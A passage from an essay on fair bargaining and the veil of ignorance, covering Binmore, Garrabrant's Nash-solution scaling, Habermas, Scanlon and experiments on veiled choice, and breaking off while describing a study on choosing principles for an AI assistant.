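What the parties can agree on in the third step depends on what happens after the fourth. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, a lecture to the British Academy, held that the outcome is utilitarian if an outside power enforces the deal and egalitarian if nobody does. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, gives the two rules as formulas. With u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> for the signatories' utilities, they are:

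- utilitarian: make u<sub>A</sub>/w<sub>A</sub> + u<sub>B</sub>/w<sub>B</sub> as large as possible
- egalitarian: make (u<sub>A</sub> − 40)/w<sub>A</sub> equal to (u<sub>B</sub> − 4)/w<sub>B</sub>, with both as large as possible

The utilitarian case works like Harsanyi's, so when both indices are 1, the parties agree that A should take everything. But the party that turns out to represent B would have done better by refusing, so only an outside power can make it keep the agreement.

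Without such a power, Binmore lets either party demand a re-run of the whole exercise if it dislikes the role it has drawn. A simplified calculation shows why this leads to equal gains. Suppose the parties have agreed on x = 0.65, which brings A a gain of 25 and B a gain of 10. The party that finds itself representing B would rather go back behind the veil, where the same deal is worth an average gain of 17.5. If B gained more than A, A's party would be the one to object. Neither wants a re-run only if the gains are equal:

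100x − 40 = 40(1 − x) − 4, so 140x = 76 and x ≈ 0.543.

A then gets 54.3 units of utility and B gets 18.3, a gain of about 14.3 for each.

Binmore notes that maximin recommends this when the parties apply it to gains, measured in units of the social indices, instead of to utilities. Maximin applied to utilities gave A two sevenths of the resource, less than A could have had alone, whereas a rule based on gains never leaves either signatory worse off than it would be without an agreement.

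It also rewards threats, because the veil hides who has which fallback but still lets the fallbacks affect the result. If A raises its fallback from 40 to 60 in advance, the equal-gains division moves from 0.543 to 0.686, and A gets 14.3 more units of utility. Under the Nash solution, the same change gives A only 10 more. This veil therefore would not suit a designer who wants to remove bargaining power.

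Moehler thought choosing between Rawls and Harsanyi meant choosing a moral ideal. For Binmore, signatories would instead ask who can make them comply. Two companies answerable to the same court would get the utilitarian division, while two states with no authority above them would get the egalitarian one.

Binmore accuses both Harsanyi and Rawls of inventing an enforcer. Harsanyi relied on the parties' moral commitment to the deal, and Rawls on a natural duty to comply with just institutions. As evidence, Binmore cites experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated than that both did. After about ten rounds of playing for money, nearly all subjects cheat.

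A government can be a real enforcer. In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, Binmore describes the state's role as enforcing the laws that people would make for themselves under ideally fair circumstances. But officials have their own interests, and the argument for the utilitarian rule fails if they serve those interests. Binmore's 2008 chapter suggests that the real disagreement between egalitarians and utilitarians is about when we can trust an enforcement agency not to become corrupt.

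### Where the common scale comes from

Both rules need the social indices. Multiplying B's utilities by five while keeping the indices at 1 raises the equal-gains division from 0.543 to 0.733. Binmore adopts the scale that people already use to compare one another's gains, and he explains its origin with a theory of how fairness evolved.

Binmore's theory begins with food sharing. A vampire bat that finds no blood for several nights dies, so bats feed hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones, and favour those that have fed them before. Early humans who foraged separately would have gained from a similar arrangement. When two foragers agree how to share food, neither knows who will be lucky on a given day, so they bargain behind a real veil of ignorance. Binmore argues that someone who can imagine being themselves on a bad day has most of the mental abilities needed to imagine being somebody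 else.

The first scale came from families, since evolution leads animals to care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share (a full cousin counts one eighth as much as oneself). People later treated strangers as honorary relatives and learned the appropriate indices by imitating those they admired.

Sharing rules were useful because repeated dealings allow so many stable arrangements. The *folk theorem* of game theory is, roughly, that people who are patient, expect to keep meeting and can watch one another can sustain any outcome that each prefers to the breakdown of cooperation. For A and B, this includes every division between 0.4 and 0.9. Binmore sees fairness as a quick way for a group to settle on one of them. He points to hunter-gatherer societies from Greenland to the Kalahari, which had no bosses and shared meat very equally. He also cites psychological experiments in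 which people divided a surplus in proportion to each person's perceived worth, as his egalitarian formula predicts.

Culture goes on changing the indices. Binmore argues that in a stable setting they drift until the egalitarian rule gives the same answer as the Nash solution. The indices for A and B would then be in the ratio of their gains at x = 0.65, which is 25 to 10. Substituting these numbers gives:

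(100x − 40)/25 = (36 − 40x)/10, so x = 0.65.

| What the parties assume | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement, equal indices | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| No enforcement, equal indices | 0.543 | 54.3 | 18.3 |
| No enforcement, indices of 25 and 10 | 0.65 | 65 | 14 |

Once the indices have finished adjusting, parties behind the veil reach the same division they would have reached by bargaining openly, though with less arguing.

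### Objections to the evolutionary story

Robert Sugden, an economist who responded to Binmore's lecture, doubted that everyday fairness involves a hypothetical bargain. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the first to arrive goes first. Drivers follow this convention because they expect others to, and they resent people who break it. They do this without comparing anyone's utilities. Sugden thought such rules spread because they are easy to learn and apply to new cases. Binmore replied that he too believed in gradual cultural evolution, but that Rawls and Harsanyi had identified something real about fairness norms in particular.

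Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, raised a more damaging objection to Binmore, based on how closely our ancestors watched one another. If hunter-gatherers saw nearly everything their neighbours did, they could have settled on an arrangement by plain bargaining, and anyone inclined to imagine a veil would have lost out to tougher negotiators. If they often went unobserved, as people gathering honey in a forest surely did, determined cheats would have ruined many of the arrangements that fairness was supposed to select.

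Seabright's solution is that people evolved a taste for returning kindness and punishing cheats, even when doing so leaves them worse off. A few such people can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish people too, because the selfish then want a reputation for being trustworthy. He granted that people play the Prisoner's Dilemma more selfishly with practice, but noted that this is less true of other games. If he is right, many agreements fall between Binmore's two cases, since the parties will keep some promises that nobody enforces.

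A designer could reject the evolutionary story and still accept the argument about enforcement, but the scale of comparison is harder to separate from that story. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński draws on earlier critics to argue that indices shaped by culture also reflect existing inequalities of power. Binmore's indices therefore bring back the influence of status that Rawls wanted his veil to exclude, and an "egalitarian" division that uses them may have little to do with equality.

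Binmore accepts most of this description. He says fairness norms evolved to balance power and were never a substitute for it, and that reformers waste their time telling people how they ought to compare one another's gains. People won't consent to a change on grounds of fairness if its benefits and burdens seem unfair by the standards they already hold.

This reply is reasonable for a village with long-established customs, but it helps less with a new agreement between signatories who share no customs. A conservation body and a housing association may never have had to compare a wetland with a block of flats, so they have no inherited index. Ślepowroński makes the related point that Binmore himself warns against extending the habits of small groups to whole societies, yet wants people to use the original position for large reforms. Ślepowroński also complains that Binmore doesn't compare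 fairness with markets or hierarchies, which coordinate large groups too.

### A scale on which both rules agree

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant found a way to set the scale without any history. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, starts with someone who wants to satisfy everybody's preferences and forgets who they are. A utilitarian in this position maximises average utility, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever does worst. They need different information:

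| Information | Utilitarian | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of being each person | Needed | Not needed |
| The zero point of each person's utility | Not needed | Needed |
| The scale of each person's utility | Needed | Needed |

The zero points make no difference to a utilitarian because moving them adds the same constant to every option's total utility. The choice of scale can distort either rule. A utilitarian will give nearly everything to Cookie Monster if each cookie brings him an enormous amount of utility, and an egalitarian will give nearly everything to Oscar the Grouch if he can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit of utility.

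Garrabrant thought the probabilities and zero points were easier to settle than the scales. He showed that once we have them, there is always a set of scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same option, and that this option is the Nash solution. When the probabilities are unequal, it is a version of the Nash solution that gives people different weights. The proof assumes that the chooser may randomise and that some option puts everyone above zero. It goes roughly as follows:

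1. Measure each person's utility from their zero point, and choose the option with the highest average logarithm of utility, weighted by the probabilities. With equal probabilities, this is the same as maximising the product.
2. Changing a person's scale only adds a constant to their logarithm, so the choice stays the same. We can therefore set the scales so that everyone gets exactly 1 under the chosen option.
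3. Close to 1, a small change in a number changes its logarithm by almost exactly the same amount. If another option had an average above 1, a small chance of switching to it would raise the average logarithm too. But the average logarithm is already as high as possible, so no option has an average above 1, and the utilitarian accepts the chosen one.
4. If somebody could get more than 1 while everyone else kept at least 1, the average would exceed 1, which step 3 rules out. The egalitarian therefore accepts the same option.

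For A and B, the zero points are the fallbacks of 40 and 4, and the Nash solution brings gains of 25 and 10. Measuring A's gain in units of 25 and B's in units of 10 gives:

- for A, (100x − 40)/25 = 4x − 1.6
- for B, (36 − 40x)/10 = 3.6 − 4x

At x = 0.65 each gets exactly 1, so the egalitarian chooses this division. The two numbers add up to 2 whatever x is, so the utilitarian is indifferent between all divisions. This tie occurs because both utilities are straight lines. If B instead has the cautious utility function used earlier, 40√(1 − x), and would still hold a tenth of the resource without an agreement, the gains at the Nash solution are about 28.1 for A and 9.9 for B. When each person's gain is measured in units of these amounts, both rules select only x ≈ 0.68.

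Binmore expects culture to produce these same scales. In his 2008 chapter, he says that the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions can coincide once the standard of comparison has evolved. Garrabrant constructs the scales so that the two solutions coincide, which suits signatories with no shared culture.

The construction also makes the result less sensitive to how the designer counts the parties. When B was a group of three people and the observer had an equal chance of being any of the four, maximizing average utility gave B's group the whole resource. With the same probabilities, Garrabrant's method gives A 52.5 per cent. A keeps the 40 per cent it would have had alone, plus a quarter of the 50 per cent that a dispute would have destroyed.

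It does not show, however, that 25 units of A's utility are worth the same as 10 of B's. We find that exchange rate by working out the Nash solution first, so it cannot give an independent reason to prefer that solution. If one unit is the same benefit for both, as we have assumed, the utilitarian should still give everything to A and the egalitarian should still choose 0.543. Garrabrant suggested that people might want the Nash solution for the sake of fairness even if they could compare utilities, but that is a further moral claim.

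The zero points also need defending. He proposed that they might describe a default world in which everybody can do at least that well. For A and B, this reopens the earlier argument about threats, because a different baseline, such as the one Gauthier's proviso sets, would change the answer.

### The limits on uniqueness

Garrabrant originally claimed that the solution was almost unique. In the comments, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether he had proved this, and Garrabrant withdrew the claim and gave a counterexample with three people, each equally likely. The first person can have any utility up to 1, whatever the others get. The squares of the second and third people's utilities cannot add up to more than 1.

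Suppose the second person gets 0.6 and the third gets 0.8. Multiply the first person's utility by 0.1, the second's by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8. The first person is now the worst off, with 0.1, and cannot get more, so an egalitarian who looks only at the lowest utility has no objection. The total of the rescaled utilities is also as high as possible. But other multipliers give the same two results if the second person gets 0.8 and the third gets 0.6, or for any other point on the trade-off where both get something. The Nash solution would give the second and third about 0.71 each.

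Garrabrant noted that the problem disappears when there are only two people. It also disappears if we require everyone to end up with the same utility on the chosen scales, which he considered closer to the spirit of egalitarianism. Even then, only the utilities are unique, since several policies might produce them. He was unsure what happens under a third version, in which the egalitarian first helps the worst off as much as possible and then helps those who can still gain.

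Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that people do not come with utility functions, so somebody has to model what they want, and different modelling assumptions give different answers. He added that an agent might use its assumptions to smuggle knowledge of its own identity behind the veil.

### Coalitions behind the veil

Binmore's model has only two citizens, and he admits in his 2008 chapter that this evades the problem of coalitions. Rawls's parties had no use for coalitions because they all had the same information and interests. Once the parties know enough to bargain, two of them may do better by leaving out a third.

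If three parties behind the veil can form binding coalitions, they may fail to reach a stable agreement that includes everyone, whether or not they know what each coalition would gain. Suppose three parties can produce 120 units of benefit together, any two can produce 90, and one alone can produce nothing. Equal shares would give each party 40, but any two could leave and take 45 each. Every other division of the 120 has the same problem, because some pair always gets 80 or less between them and could get 90 by leaving.

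Hiding the signatories' names does not help here, because a party can see that it would rather be inside the pair than outside, whoever it represents. The Nash solution for three parties gives equal shares in this case, regardless of what pairs could do. A designer with more than two signatories could forbid separate deals, as Rawls's imaginary referee did, but would then need someone to enforce the ban.

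## Known identities without threats: Habermas and Scanlon

A party who knows whom it represents may bargain for its own advantage. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that without a veil Rawls's parties would no longer be interchangeable. Each would bring its own resources to the negotiation, and their agreement would become a bargain.

But knowing who you are does not determine what you want from a discussion or what its rules allow you to do. A landlord who knows what he earns can still look for a rent rule his tenants could accept as fair. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon both described informed people who look for terms they can justify to one another.

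### Compromise and consensus

Kis distinguishes two kinds of agreement, following the economist Alan Hamlin. In a compromise, people with conflicting interests make a trade that benefits them all. In a consensus, people share an objective, or their aims are compatible enough that they don't need to trade.

Theories of compromise have to specify the parties' features, because the result depends on the parties' skills and resources. For example, we could not calculate a Nash solution for A and B without their fallbacks of 40 and 4. A theory of consensus can ignore many of these features, and must remove any that would distort or prevent agreement. Rawls removed them by hiding them from the parties.

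A designer can also let the parties know about themselves but restrict their arguments. Kis mentions the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who took this approach to public debate. A participant in Ackerman's discussion may know that he is rich, but he cannot justify a larger share by saying that he is a better person than everybody else.

### Habermas's practical discourse

Habermas developed discourse ethics in the 1980s. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion of what to do in which people try to persuade one another by reasons alone. Everyone affected must be able to accept the foreseeable effects of general compliance with the norm on each person's interests.

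The discussion has rules, which Habermas adapted from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim, make any claim, and express their own attitudes, wishes and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.

Here the owner of the village's only well knows that she owns it, and she may argue that she should get more water because she paid for the digging. The other villagers can then ask what it cost and whether they have already repaid her. She still has her threat advantage, but she cannot use it as an argument, because threatening to close the well gives the others a motive to give in without giving them a reason to think her proposal is right.

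Participants may also change their minds about what they need. A farmer who demands water every morning might learn from a neighbour that his crops would do better with a longer soak once a week. Nash's bargainers, by contrast, have fixed utilities.

The rules need a justification. Kis explains that Rawls did not want to derive fair conditions for a contract from an earlier contract, because the earlier contract would need fair conditions too, and so on without end. Rawls relied on reflective equilibrium instead. Habermas argued that anyone who seriously tries to convince others already accepts the rules of discourse. It would be contradictory to claim that someone was convinced by good reasons when they had no chance to hear the objections. This argument has less force against someone who would rather fight than discuss.

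Habermas allowed people to bargain instead of seeking consensus when their interests have too little in common, provided they could justify the bargaining procedure in a discourse. The procedure should give them equal chances to influence one another. A's and B's interests may well have too little in common, since both want the fixed resource they are dividing. They could still use a discourse to decide whether A's higher fallback should count.

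### The exchange with Rawls

In 1995 *The Journal of Philosophy* published Habermas's critique of Rawls and Rawls's reply. Habermas shared Rawls's aims and accepted his main results but objected to how Rawls reached them (Matulović, *Rasprava Habermas-Rawls*, 1996).

One of Habermas's objections was that the veil, by withholding information, gives all the parties the same perspective from the start, so one of them can reason for everyone. Habermas thought people should reach a shared perspective by learning how a proposal looks to each of the others. Otherwise the theorist has to decide in advance what is relevant. Suppose the designer of an original position lists income and public office as primary goods but forgets that people need time to look after their children. A parent in a real discussion could point this out, whereas a party behind the veil does not know whether it represents a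 parent and has to work with the list it is given.

Rawls replied that his parties were artificial characters in a thought experiment, and that real citizens had to judge both the set-up and its results. A parent who noticed the omission could therefore ask for a better list. Rawls also denied that Habermas's approach was purely procedural. He argued that we call a procedure fair partly because we expect it to produce fair results, so the rules of discourse also depend on ideas about justice.

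Rawls's first reply works because the reasoning behind the veil does not bind anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the objection that hypothetical agreements cannot create obligations. It answers that Rawls meant the original position to help people work out what their existing convictions commit them to. But if signatories agree to be bound by a simulation and cannot revise the set-up after seeing the result, an omission by the designer becomes part of the agreement.

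Simulating a discourse does not fully satisfy Habermas either, since he wanted the affected people themselves to take part. A model of B may know B's needs and still miss an objection that B would have raised. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the signatories read the simulated discussion and add to it before it becomes binding. (The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator covered in a later section, works with statements from real participants.)

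### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's theory needs neither a veil nor an actual conversation. According to *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism* (Cohen, 2015), he first presented it in the essay "Contractualism and Utilitarianism". Under the theory, an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that nobody could "reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". Lying, for example, is wrong because people could reasonably reject principles that permit it.

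The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* points out that people applying the contractualist test know their own circumstances. They consider everyone's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to others, whereas Rawls's parties do so because they might turn out to be anyone. The test depends on whether a person could reasonably reject a principle, so a stubborn person cannot veto a fair one, and a self-sacrificing person does not lose protection by being willing to accept anything.

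Informed parties can apply the test by comparing complaints one by one:

1. Take a proposed principle and ask what objection each person would have to living under it.
2. Ask what objections people would have to the alternatives.
3. If every alternative would burden somebody much more heavily, the person objecting to the proposal should withdraw the complaint. If some alternative burdens nobody as much, the complaint may be enough to reject the proposal.

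In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls this kind of justification interactive, because the strength of one person's case depends on everyone else's reasons. He contrasts it with the theories of Gauthier and Gaus. Under Gaus's theory, each person must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a rule to having no rule. A single person who thinks the poor deserve no help could therefore block a duty to help them. Under Scanlon's test, that person would also have to consider poor people's reasons for wanting help.

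A complaint can concern more than a loss of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that distributes benefits by race with a lottery that distributes the same benefits at random. Someone who gets nothing under either has a stronger complaint against the racial rule, because it also fails to respect them as a person.

People also have reasons to want security, which depends on the general effects of a principle. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which Grey could give an organ to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. Parfit took Scanlon's theory to imply that Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon replied that if people had to hand over organs whenever somebody else would benefit more, White would also have to give up the organ he received as soon as someone else could benefit more from it. White therefore has much less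 to gain from such a rule than the single case suggests.

### B's complaint and A's complaint

If A takes everything (x = 1), B gets nothing, which is less than its fallback. B can point out that at x = 0.65 it would get 14 and A would still have 65, well above A's fallback. A could reply that it would lose 35 units while B would gain only 14. If the parties compared only these amounts, A's complaint would always be stronger, because any given share is worth 2.5 times as much to A as to B.

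Under Scanlon's theory, B has two answers. Scanlon was inclined to agree with Parfit that people may have a stronger reason to want a benefit the worse off they would be without it, and here B would have nothing. B can also object to the principle of giving a resource to whoever gets the most out of it. A's share, like White's organ, would be secure only until someone appeared who could use it better. These answers, together with B's loss compared with having no agreement, seem sufficient reason to reject x = 1.

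A has a complaint against the maximin division, x = 2/7, which also leaves A below its fallback of 40. Equal shares would give A 21.4 more units and B 8.6 fewer, and B would still have five times its fallback. It therefore seems reasonable for A to reject 2/7. A's complaint would be weaker if its fallback came from seizing B's land, because B could reasonably reject a principle that rewarded the seizure.

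The parties would find it harder to choose between equal shares and x = 0.65. A would get 15 more units at 0.65, and could add that each party then gives up half of its largest possible gain. B would get 6 more units from equal shares, and could add that it has the lower utility under either division. Neither party's complaint is clearly strong enough to rule out the other's proposal.

The parties could get an exact answer if they agreed on how to measure a burden. Kis reads the test as letting a person reject a principle if some alternative burdens nobody as heavily as the principle burdens that person. On this reading, the parties should make the largest burden as small as possible, and each measure leads to a different division:

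| What counts as a burden | A's share |
|---|---|
| Having a low utility | 0.286 |
| Gaining few units over the fallback | 0.543 |
| Giving up a large fraction of the largest possible gain | 0.65 |
| Falling many units short of what the whole resource would bring | 0.714 |

The first three rows match maximin, Binmore's equal gains and Gauthier's rule. Scanlon does not choose one of these measures. He says the strength of a reason does not always depend on a quantity, even when one is available. His theory requires only yes-or-no judgements about whether a particular reason is sufficient, given the reasons against it, and he accepts that some of these questions may have no definite answer. The test can therefore rule out extreme divisions and leave several in the middle.

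If A and B need a single number, they can choose a further procedure to select one. Scanlon discusses a similar problem with privacy. People need some conventions to protect it, but various conventions would do. If people already follow one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, it is wrong to violate it. If they have none, each person should help to establish one, but the theory does not determine which. By the same reasoning, A and B could adopt the Nash solution as a convention, even though Scanlon's test alone would not lead them to it.

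### When several people share a complaint

Suppose again that B is a group of three people, each of whom gets the utility listed for B. Scanlon originally compared only the strongest individual reason on each side, so the group's size made no difference. In 2025 he called this a mistake, because it did not take everyone's reasons into account.

In his example, a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or several on another. The single stranger has to consider the reasons of all the others when deciding whether to reject a principle of saving the larger group. One of these reasons balances the stranger's own, but nothing balances the rest, so rejecting the principle would be unreasonable.

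A member of the larger group cannot add her companions' reasons to her own complaint, since those reasons are not personal to her. But saving her group also saves her companions, whose reasons counterbalance those of the people on the other rock. Her own reason is then enough to reject a principle that would let the rescuer save the smaller group.

This method works when everyone stands to lose the same thing. But A and the members of B's group have different amounts at stake, so the parties would need to judge how many smaller losses balance a larger one. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of this. His test requires the parties to make interpersonal comparisons, though not to have a complete common scale of utility.

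### Whether "reasonable" assumes the answer

Scanlon's parties have no veil to make them impartial, so they have to be reasonable instead. Critics suspect that the word "reasonable" supplies the moral content that a veil would otherwise have provided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection as one of circularity. If people can reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, they must know which acts are wrong before they apply the test, so they do not need it.

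The encyclopedia replies that people may not cite wrongness as a reason. They have to describe how the principle would treat them, and only a comparison of everyone's complaints can show whether an act is wrong.

Scanlon adds that "reasonable" is not a moral term. It refers to what somebody has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. Calling a person unreasonable for ignoring clear evidence, for instance, is not a moral criticism. For Scanlon, the moral content comes from choosing which reasons count and how much. People may cite only the ways a principle would affect their own lives, and similar reasons have equal weight whoever has them.

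Scanlon accepts that these are moral conditions but denies that they make his theory circular. The theory is meant to explain why we should care about right and wrong, and he answers that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons equally seriously. If White asks why Grey may keep his organ, answering that Grey has a right to it only raises the question of why that right matters. Scanlon can instead explain what it would be like for everyone, including White, to live without secure possession of their organs.

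Scanlon also considered whether the comparison between people could be reduced to one person's choice, much as it is behind a veil. Anybody might need an organ or have to give one up, so we could ask which rule one person would prefer and apply the answer to everyone. He thought this fails when either preference would be reasonable. You might sensibly give up secure possession of your own organs in return for a claim on other people's, but that does not entitle you to impose the exchange on someone who would sensibly refuse it.

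Scanlon acknowledges a practical difficulty with his reply, which is that judgements about whether a reason is sufficient may be less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain. Most people are sure that Grey may keep his organ, but less sure how to weigh security against the need for help. Scanlon also says that whether a reason is relevant to a decision is, broadly speaking, a moral question. The designer of a simulation would have to build answers to such questions into the modelled parties, and two careful designers might choose different answers.

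Kis argues that people with different values cannot make these comparisons neutrally. He imagines a society based on private property and markets, and another based on shared ownership and personal ties. Each has some poor members who would feel at home only in the other. Kis says we must know whose view of a good life is correct before we can decide which group has the stronger complaint, because feeling deprived because of a false belief does not justify a claim on resources. The conservation body and the housing association would face the same problem.

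The conservation body would have a further difficulty, because Scanlon does not let people reject a principle on the grounds that its results are bad in themselves. The body could object on behalf of members who would miss a wetland, but not for the wetland's own sake. Scanlon recognises other moral reasons, including reasons not to make animals suffer, but they fall outside this part of his theory, so a signatory whose main purpose is to protect something other than people would have to leave its most important reason out of the deliberation.

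## Experiments comparing veiled and informed choosers

Rawls predicted that people behind a veil would protect the worst-off, and Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise average utility. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how real people choose a rule for a group before learning their own place in it. Volunteers cannot forget their names or their religion, so experimenters usually hide only who will get which payoff. Some experiments compare the volunteers' choices with the two predictions, and others compare them with the choices of people who know their place.

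### Groups that choose an income rule

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people in something like the original position would agree unanimously, and whether they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the whole series of 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

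The students worked in groups of five and first learned about four rules for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a floor
- make the average as high as possible, provided the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit

In the standard version, each student practised by choosing rules for sample societies and drawing a slip that assigned them to an income class. They earned $1 for each $10,000 of income. In one case, a student who drew the lowest class would get $1.30 under the rule that raised the lowest income and 60 cents under the rule that raised the average.

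The group then chose one rule to determine a larger payment. The students could propose rules of their own and had to reach a unanimous decision by secret ballot. They did not know which income distributions were available and would draw their places at random after the vote. If they failed to agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution at random.

Every group that could talk for as long as it wanted reached agreement. Seven Polish groups, whose discussions the experimenters ended after five minutes, did not. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78 per cent chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average income with no conditions, and only one chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. The students often said that nobody should starve, but they worried that a generous floor would discourage work, and many wanted to keep the chance of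 becoming rich.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the experiment to see whether this result depended on the design. In one version they gave each student a $40 credit, so that the group distributed losses, and in another they removed every mention of justice. These changes made no significant difference to the floor, though each comparison covered only between seven and thirteen groups and could have missed a real effect. In a further version, the students earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in difficult sociological prose. They chose the rule before learning what the task would be, so they could not tell whether they would be good at it.

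Polish researchers repeated the basic experiment in Warsaw, under a communist government. Nine of the 12 groups that reached agreement chose the floor rule, as did all 14 North American groups that worked under the same conditions. But the Polish groups set much higher floors, averaging about $19,700 a year, compared with averages of $10,300 to $11,300 at the three North American universities.

### What the floor rule leaves open

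The floor rule comes closer to Rawls or to Harsanyi depending on how high the floor is. Suppose the parties in the two-signatory example maximise average utility but guarantee each signatory a minimum. A gains more utility from every slice than B does, so B receives just enough to reach the minimum and A receives the rest.

| Guaranteed minimum | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
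| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 90 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.625 | 62.5 | 15 |
| 28.6 | 2/7 | 28.6 | 28.6 |

With no minimum, this rule gives Harsanyi's division, and with the highest possible minimum it gives the maximin division. Two groups could therefore choose the same rule and divide the resource very differently. The students' minimums ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, so the groups agreed with one another much less than their choice of rule suggests.

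The result does not refute Harsanyi either, because he predicted that people would maximise average utility, not average income. For example, one society might offer equal chances of earning $5,000 or $45,000, and another equal chances of earning $12,000 or $36,000. The first has the higher average income, but someone whose utility is the square root of their income would prefer the second, which gives them an average utility of about 150 instead of 141. Students who did not know which distributions they might face could have wanted an income floor for this reason.

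The evidence against the difference principle is clearer, because a group that cared only about its poorest member would have had no reason to settle for less than the highest possible minimum income. The rule most groups chose resembles the rival principle that Rawls had trouble answering, which guarantees a social minimum and then maximises the average. However, the groups chose only a rule for income, so their choice does not test Rawls's claims about liberty.

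The students also knew a good deal about themselves. One told the group, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money." Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no significant link between the students' backgrounds and their groups' choice of rule. This is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because nearly four fifths of the groups chose the same rule, leaving little variation for background to explain.

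### Reasoning as if you might be anyone affected

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, used the veil as an exercise before a moral judgement, in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One of their cases was the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth person off a bridge into its path. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, explain the procedure:

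1. Participants in the veil group imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the six people. They say what they would want the decision-maker to do, thinking only of themselves. Pushing gives them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing gives them one in six.
2. They then judge whether it is acceptable to push in the ordinary version, without imagining that they are one of the six. The control group does only this part.

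People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real choice between giving money to a more effective charity or a less effective one.

Huang and colleagues tested whether any exercise with probabilities would make people more calculating. They asked 735 participants about a car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, so that everyone counted equally. A comparison group imagined a nine in ten chance, which required the same arithmetic without the impartiality. The veil group was more in favour of saving the pedestrians. The reversed odds may also have made the comparison group favour the passenger, but Huang and colleagues reported that anchoring, the tendency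 to stay close to an earlier answer, could not explain their findings.

The 2021 experiments examined a bias that came from participants' own circumstances. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if given the ventilator. Older participants in the control group tended to oppose favouring the younger patient, but older participants who had first imagined having an even chance of being either patient tended to support it. The study had 414 participants, and the researchers found the same pattern in a replication with 1,276.

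These experiments do not show which rule people follow behind a veil because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, their dilemmas do not separate a utilitarian choice from a maximin one. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever the choice, so the worst outcome is the same. A follower of maximin could break the tie by looking at the next-worst-off person, and would then also save the five. In the ventilator case, saving the younger patient adds more years of life in total, and it also makes the shorter of the two lives 65 years long instead of 25.

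The exercise may not have a lasting effect on how people think. Product on Purpose's *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning*, an unofficial guide to the technique, reports that in the seventh experiment the effect did not carry over from one dilemma to another. If so, a designer could not rely on one veiled exercise at the start to keep informed parties impartial on every later topic.

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their results support consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. But the exercise builds in Harsanyi's equal chances. A self-interested person with those odds will usually want to save the larger group, so it is unsurprising that the exercise moves people toward that choice. Someone who thinks pushing violates the sixth person's rights could reply that the exercise left those rights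 out.

*Moral Decision Making*, a critical review (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2021), connects veil reasoning with research on how easily people can take the perspective of everyone a decision affects. This suggests an alternative closer to Habermas's approach, in which people know who they are but learn in detail how the decision looks to the others. Huang and colleagues found that general perspective-taking did not account for their results, so having an equal chance of being anyone affected probably has an effect beyond perspective-taking.

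### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) compared veiled and informed choosers directly in five studies with 2,508 participants in Britain. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. Each player had their own field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies the participants thought they were people.

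An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose its principle, which was either to help the players in the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the richest. Informed participants knew their own field when they chose, and veiled participants found out afterwards.

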